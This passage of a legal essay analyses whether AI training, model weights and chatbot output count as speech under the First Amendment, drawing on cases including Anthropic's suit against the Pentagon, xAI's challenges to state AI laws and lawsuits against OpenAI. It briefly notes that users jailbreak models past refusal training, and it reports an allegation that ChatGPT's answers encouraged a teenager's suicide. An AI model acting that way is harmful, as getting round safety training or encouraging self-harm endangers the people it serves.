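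Özden considers the objection that his argument would protect too much. He imagines a company whose robot bodyguards kill innocent people because its training document allows deadly force too readily. Under his theory, a law against training a robot to kill would face strict scrutiny, but a law against robots killing people would not, because the company could comply by adding a physical safety device without changing the document. He accepts strict scrutiny for the first law because, without First Amendment protection, Congress could require every model to support the current administration.

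Judge Rita Lin did not need to treat training, releasing or running a model as expression to rule for Anthropic on August 27, 2026. The Daily Journal quoted her as holding that the government's actions "constituted unlawful retaliation in violation of the First Amendment". The speech behind that finding was the company's criticism of the government. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes her as writing that officials may not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views". She also held that the government had denied Anthropic the process the Fifth Amendment requires before such a penalty, and she ruled for the company on much of its claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions.

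Guariglia (2026) notes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that the court left open whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are themselves protected speech. A company that had nothing to do with AI could have won on the same ground of retaliation, so the ruling is weak support for the idea that training is expression. ABC News expected the government to contest the ruling, and a narrower case about a different supply chain rule was still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington.

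### Releasing the weights

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. Arguments about whether publishing weights is speech usually start with cases from around 2000 about source code, the human-readable form in which programmers write software.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Encryption software was then a controlled export, and the State Department refused him permission to publish either the code or a paper describing it. A district court held that both were speech and that the licensing rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before publishing. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed in 1999 that source code is protected, because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other much as mathematicians use equations. The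 full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the dispute ended before it ruled, so the opinion is not binding precedent.

Two other appeals courts reached similar conclusions in decisions that still stand. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), also about encryption exports, the Sixth Circuit protected source code as an "expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". But it said courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's interest in regulating it. The Second Circuit did so in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which concerned a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court held that the First Amendment covered the code but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did and restricted speech only incidentally.

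Weights lack the human readability that persuaded these courts. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, compares a few lines of Python, which anyone with basic training can follow, with a list of weights, which even an expert cannot. A real model has billions of weights. He argues that weights instruct a machine and that people do not use them to convey ideas to one another.

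He also rejects the argument that a model's weights are speech because an expert can learn about the model by studying them. He borrows his answer from the law professor Orin Kerr, who objected to *Junger* because everything conveys information about itself. The best way to explain a padlock may be to hand someone the padlock, and the best way to teach bank robbery may be to rob a bank, but that does not make the padlock or the robbery speech.

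Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach the same conclusion about weights. But they think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, because engineers write them in readable code, discuss them and learn them in graduate courses. They compare weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer produces from source code, and say that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*. This overstates the precedent, because the panel expressly made no ruling on object code, as Rozenshtein explains. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also consider weights predominantly functional and describe releasing them as conduct.

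Paradis takes the opposite view. He thinks the algorithms deserve less protection than the weights, because algorithms are instructions and courts usually apply only intermediate scrutiny to rules about instructions. The weights of a language model are data that represent an enormous collection of speech selected by people, so he would treat them as pure speech and apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict their size, development or release. He does not think it matters that nobody can read the weights, because nobody can read the pits on a compact disc or the pulses in a fiber-optic cable either. The First Amendment also protects music, even though music often expresses no definite idea.

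Paradis's point about readability is a good one, and it shows that Rozenshtein's side-by-side comparison cannot settle the question by itself. But a disc decodes into a particular song that someone recorded, while weights yield no particular text until a user supplies a prompt, and the developer has usually never seen the text that results. Paradis acknowledges that a language model does not reproduce its sources as faithfully as a disc does, but replies that existing doctrine does not make this difference relevant. It becomes relevant when a court asks what the release communicates and to whom.

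The Spence test requires that a person intend to convey a particular message and that viewers be likely to understand it. A company that posts a file of weights may intend to support open research or to win customers, and the file looks the same either way. Rozenshtein allows for the rare case in which someone releases weights as a protest against AI regulation. Such a release could pass the test if the context made the point clear, as the invasion of Cambodia did for Spence's flag. Even then, the person would lose, as O'Brien did, if the restriction met the same four conditions as the draft-card law.

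Rozenshtein's other exception is for users. The government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because the disc contains unreadable object code, and he thinks a restriction on weights might similarly violate the rights of people who want to use the model. He expects this exception to matter little, because most users reach models over the internet and never need the weights. The argument is stronger for people who run open models on their own machines, since a ban on release would take away the weights they use.

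By October 2026, no consensus had emerged on whether model weights are speech. That month, Vagle (2026) called the question unclear in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, but he would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

### Running a model

When a chatbot answers a prompt, a computer performs calculations on the user's words and the model's weights. These calculations convey nothing to anyone apart from the answer they produce. Some advocates nevertheless claim a "right to compute", under which the First Amendment would limit the government's power to restrict the calculations themselves.

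The Scientific American opinion piece *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* considers a hypothetical ban on training or using models above a certain size. Supporters would argue that the ban regulates computation and affects artists only incidentally. Opponents would answer that generative AI exists largely to produce text, images and music, so limiting computing in practice limits expression. The piece contrasts *Unsupervised*, an AI-generated artwork by Refik Anadol at New York's Museum of Modern Art, with a driverless car, whose calculations only steer it through traffic.

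That contrast suggests that any right covers what people do with the computer, not computing in general. The piece notes that a city can limit the volume of outdoor concerts if it does not single out one kind of music. A size limit that applied equally to models for art, chemistry and driving would closely resemble a noise limit, and a court would probably review it under *O'Brien*. A limit on chatbots alone would be harder to describe that way. Montana created a right to compute by statute in 2025, but a state law cannot settle what the First Amendment means or restrain Congress.

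A ruling on social media feeds bears more directly on whether an automated system's choices are expression. California's SB 976 bars platforms from showing minors personalized feeds based on their past behavior unless a parent consents, and limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day. Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court in San Jose to block parts of the law. On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused, finding them unlikely to succeed on their First Amendment claim.

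Davila accepted that removing posts can be expressive, since a platform that bars content promoting self-harm is making a value judgment. But a feed recommends cat videos because an algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, not because an executive believes they are good. He called a personalized feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

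*Moody* left this question open. Justice Barrett raised it in her concurrence, where she asked about an algorithm that just shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects that Davila and a few other judges have treated her question as if it were a holding. In September 2026, the dean of UC Berkeley's law school and other professors told the Ninth Circuit that the First Amendment protects judgments about which messages fit together in a compilation, according to MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026).

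The line between blocking and recommending is less clear than Davila made it. A tabloid editor who prints whatever sells is also predicting what readers want, and nobody doubts that the tabloid is speech. But the editor sees the stories, while nobody at a platform sees most of what its algorithm recommends. People also choose to rank posts by predicted interest, though a court could reasonably regard that as a choice about how to keep people watching.

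Davila's reasoning, if applied to a chatbot, would protect trained refusals more readily than ordinary answers. But the mirror comparison does not fit many ordinary answers. A user who asks about the western corn rootworm gets information that does not come from their own interests or past behavior.

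## What the classification means for AI laws and lawsuits

Suppose a state bans companies from releasing any model that will explain how to make VX, a nerve agent. The First Amendment test a court would apply to the ban depends on how the court classifies the explanation.

### A law against nerve-agent instructions

Salib uses the example of a law restricting AI output that explains how to make VX, a nerve agent. If AI output is protected speech, this law would face strict scrutiny because it restricts speech based on its content: an official would have to read the instructions to know whether they were for a toxin or for bubble bath. Salib thinks the law might survive if it covered only the most dangerous output, because preventing chemical attacks is probably a compelling interest.

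Salib doubts that such a narrow law would work, however. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the training (known as jailbreaking). Regulators who test a model before release cannot try every prompt that millions of users will think of. He would therefore have the law also respond to milder warning signs, such as instructions for making tear gas or rat poison, because a cleverer user may be able to get instructions for VX from the same model.

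He calls this margin a "buffer zone". It is hard to defend under strict scrutiny because it restricts information much less dangerous than what the state fears. He points to *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), in which the Supreme Court kept a law against online pornography on hold because filtering software might protect children while restricting less speech. A state could improve its chances if tests showed that models explaining tear gas often go on to explain VX. It could also respond to a tear-gas answer by requiring more testing instead of banning the model.

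A court might instead apply *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction for what he said at a rally. Under *Brandenburg*, the government may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Salib argues that AI safety laws would have trouble meeting both the intent and imminence requirements. Developers usually do not want their models to help poisoners, and testing before release is meant to allow action long before an attack is imminent.

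*Brandenburg* may not apply to instructions, though. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a contract-killing manual that the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals, a concession AI developers are unlikely to make.

The state has a stronger case if the law burdens speech only incidentally, because *O'Brien* then applies. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* makes this argument for SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to certify that a model lacked certain hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone make a mass-casualty weapon, or to take precautions against its misuse. The Supreme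 Court has held that preventing petty crime is a substantial interest, so preventing such attacks plainly is too. The state also would not have to choose the least restrictive method, which makes a buffer zone much easier to defend.

The article describes a hypothetical regulation under which experts try to get a model to design a bioweapon. If they succeed, the developer must add effective controls or shelve the model. The article compares the regulation to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even though it prevents protesters from burning effigies. The regulation could still be invalid if officials rejected every developer's certification without reading it, or deliberately set a standard that nobody could meet.

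The comparison with fire is imperfect because a burning effigy can start a wildfire whether or not anyone understands the protest, while VX instructions are dangerous only because a reader can understand and follow them. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court declined to apply *O'Brien* to a federal ban on helping terrorist groups when the help was training and advice, because people broke the law by communicating a message. The Court applied more demanding review and still upheld the ban, deferring to Congress and the executive branch on national security. A state could not count on the same deference. *O'Brien* fits better when a law restricts the release of weights, since a computer can run them whether or not anyone can read them.

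If no speech is involved, rational basis review applies and the state would almost certainly win, even on the buffer zone. But a law that forbade chatbots to criticize the governor would be just as easy to defend under that review. Even the Lawfare article, which favors safety laws, says courts would be right to strike down a ban on AI criticism of the government. For courts to do that, someone's First Amendment rights must be at stake, even if neither the developer nor the model is speaking.

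### The rights of readers and users

Readers have First Amendment rights of their own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had the post office hold foreign mail that officials considered communist propaganda unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont had sued after the post office held a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to him. The Court ruled that the law burdened the addressee's rights, and did not ask whether the magazine's publishers in China had any.

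In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man merely for possessing obscene films in his home, even though it could punish people for distributing them. The Court described the right to receive information and ideas, whatever their social worth, as well established.

*Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) shows how weak the right to hear a speaker can be. American professors had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, and the government refused to let him into the country. The Court accepted that the professors had a First Amendment interest in hearing him in person, but held that the government needed only a legitimate and genuine reason to exclude him. Congress has unusually broad power over immigration, so courts may not apply the same reasoning to laws about chatbots.

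Salib places AI output in two less protected categories, drawing on listeners' rights. In the first, people listen to a speaker who has no First Amendment rights, as Mandel's hosts wanted to do. In the second, they use output as a tool for their own speech, for example to edit a draft or think of ideas. Laws that restrict listening or tools burden speech indirectly, so courts review them under intermediate scrutiny or a milder standard. Salib concludes that legislators would have wide but not unlimited freedom to write safety rules.

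Like the advocates of a right to compute, he compares such laws to a noise limit, which leaves a punk band free to play elsewhere or turn down the volume. A ban on punk would apply wherever the band played. A rule about what chatbots may output falls between the two. It singles out particular information, as the ban does, but people can still publish and read that information elsewhere. The comparison with a noise limit becomes less persuasive as more people rely on chatbots instead of books and websites.

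Volokh, Lemley and Henderson use listeners' rights to reach the opposite conclusion. In their 2023 essay, they argued that users' rights to listen and speak were probably a more important reason to protect output than developers' rights. *Lamont* supports them because the Court struck down the law without relying on the foreign publisher's rights. A reader's interest in an accurate account of a war, for instance, is much the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

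Supporters of full protection also fear that without it, the government could dictate political answers. A state might require every chatbot to describe the governor's budget as a success. That law would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny, and it should also fail intermediate scrutiny, because *O'Brien* requires a government interest unrelated to suppressing expression. The choice of test matters more when a law has a plausible neutral purpose, as a law requiring chatbots to give "accurate" answers about vaccines or elections might. Officials would decide what counts as accurate, and a court using intermediate scrutiny might give them more freedom to do so.

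### Licenses and release controls

The nerve-agent law could require companies to get a license from an agency before releasing a model. If the release is speech, the license requirement is a prior restraint. Courts distrust prior restraints even more than punishment afterward because they let an official suppress speech before anyone has seen it.

The Supreme Court set out the main safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a theater owner who showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. Within a short, fixed time, a censor must either approve a film or go to court to stop it. The censor must prove in court that the film is unprotected, and the court must decide promptly. In later cases, the Court also required definite standards so that officials cannot refuse permission because they dislike the speech.

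The encryption rules in *Bernstein* lacked these safeguards. The Ninth Circuit panel found that officials could refuse a license whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy interests, with no more specific standard. Some decisions had no deadline, and applicants had no meaningful way to challenge a refusal in court. A law that let an agency block any model it considered "unsafe" would have the same problems. Published tests and a deadline would reduce them, though a judge might struggle to evaluate a model's chemistry capabilities in a few days.

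If releasing weights is conduct that expresses nothing, the First Amendment does not require a licensing system to include First Amendment protections. Vagle's advice to include them anyway is practical, because the system would then not have to be scrapped if a court later decided that weights are speech.

Export controls can also restrict a model before courts settle these questions. In June 2026, the federal government imposed an export order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. A lawsuit challenged the order, and the government lifted it within three weeks. Courts often dismiss a challenge to an order that is no longer in force, unless the government is likely to impose it again. A series of short orders could therefore restrict models without any court ruling on whether releasing them is speech.

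### Disclosure rules

Disclosure laws raise a different issue because they require the company itself to speak. California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of the data used to build them. People write this summary in words, so a court need not apply the Spence test or decide whether a chatbot's output is speech.

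Compelled speech does not always get strict scrutiny. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which concerned a lawyer's advertisements, a state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and does not burden the business too much. A list of data sources looks factual, but a developer could object that the list reveals trade secrets or that customers are not being deceived.

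xAI, Grok's developer, sued on December 29, 2025. According to PPC Land, it argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continued. As Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported, he criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry and found that it had not shown it was likely to win. The law firm Jones Walker stresses that this was not a ruling that AB 2013 is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

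### Discrimination in Colorado

xAI also challenged a Colorado law that would have required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, for example in hiring. The company sued on April 9, 2026. It said the law would force it to change its training data and the standing instructions it gives its models, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes its complaint that developers would have to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems".

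Colorado could have relied on *FAIR*'s comparison of compelled speech to a ban on racial discrimination in hiring. An employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a manager or a model made the choice, and the rejection is conduct. xAI's argument is stronger for a general chatbot, because a developer trying to prevent biased decisions might also change how the chatbot discusses race or sex. A court could distinguish the hiring case from the chatbot case by asking whether the state was trying to change decisions about people or the opinions a model expresses.

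No court reached that question before Colorado repealed the original law, which it had done by mid-July (Sequeira, 2026). The US Justice Department joined the suit, but its own claim concerned equal protection, not speech (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026). In late April, a magistrate judge granted both sides' request to suspend enforcement. xAI was to file a new complaint or request an injunction within 28 days of Colorado adopting new rules or a new law (HR Dive, 2026).

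### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Minnesota's law bars companies from letting users create a realistic picture of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part the original photo did not. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Legislators approved the law by a combined vote of 197 to 1. xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool generates and edits images, sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, and called it an overbroad, content-based restriction on speech. The Justice Department supported xAI, according to Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026).

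The state's main argument was that xAI was not speaking. *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites *Spence* and argues that offering an image tool to everyone lacks the context that made the taped flag expressive. On this view, any speech in the images belongs to the users who request them.

They also argued that xAI could not assert those users' rights. Judge Conway had let Character Technologies do so in *Garcia*, but that company wanted its customers to keep receiving the output at issue. xAI says it forbids users from making nudified images, and it has sued some who did. Its interests therefore conflict with those of the users whose images the law prohibits.

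The state's argument that the law regulates a product feature and not content was less convincing, because an official has to look at a picture to know whether it breaks the law. The state's lawyers replied that the law's purpose is to stop people from using nudity as a weapon, whatever idea the picture conveys, and that it treats politicians and pop stars the same. But in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a law whose text draws distinctions based on content gets strict scrutiny even if its purpose is harmless.

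Minnesota might win even under that test. xAI conceded that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nude images of real people without their consent. Some of the images would be child sexual abuse material or obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. Because xAI challenged the whole law instead of one application of it, the company would also have to show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones.

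The first rulings in the case did not resolve these arguments. Judge Donovan Frank refused on September 4 to block the law but did not decide whether it violated the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). He thought xAI would have sued sooner if it had feared irreparable harm, and found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

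On October 2, the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while xAI appeals (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether the judges thought Grok Imagine's images were speech or disagreed with Frank about the delay.

### Lawsuits over injuries

The First Amendment also limits private lawsuits, because an award of damages for someone's words can discourage speech as much as a fine. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had identified using an encyclopedia. The Ninth Circuit held that they could not sue the publisher under product liability law, because that law covers physical objects and not the ideas in a book.

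People suing AI companies therefore try to base their claims on how a company designed its product. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. A company can check users' ages or alert a parent without changing the opinions its chatbot expresses. Courts have drawn a similar line for social media. In March 2026, a Minnesota state judge refused to dismiss a suit over TikTok's allegedly addictive features, and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites the decision as a ruling about conduct.

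The line is harder to draw when the alleged defect is a chatbot's wrong answer. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death by suicide of their sixteen-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. They allege that the company designed the product to foster dependence and that its answers encouraged him. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defense, which is weaker against a claim that the company should have ended the conversations or brought in a person than against a claim that ChatGPT should have chosen different words. But even a rule about when to end a conversation depends on what the user and the chatbot have said.

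OpenAI also faces a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, and another brought by the state of Florida. If a court treated a chatbot's answers to a gunman as protected speech, victims who blamed those answers might have to meet the *Brandenburg* test for incitement. A claim that the company ignored signs of danger in a user's messages would depend less on what the chatbot said. A state can also sue a company for misleading customers about a product's safety. The First Amendment does not protect a company's own misleading advertising, even if it protects the chatbot's output.

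Protected status also would not rule out liability for defamation or fraud. Salib warns that such claims can still be difficult because they usually depend on someone's state of mind. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official suing over a false statement must prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The Supreme Court later extended this rule to public figures, but private individuals generally must prove at least negligence.

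ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The journalist did not believe it. Walters sued OpenAI, and in 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company, partly because Walters had not shown that it was negligent or knew the claim was false. A company that kept repeating such a claim after the victim complained would find it harder to deny knowing the claim was false.
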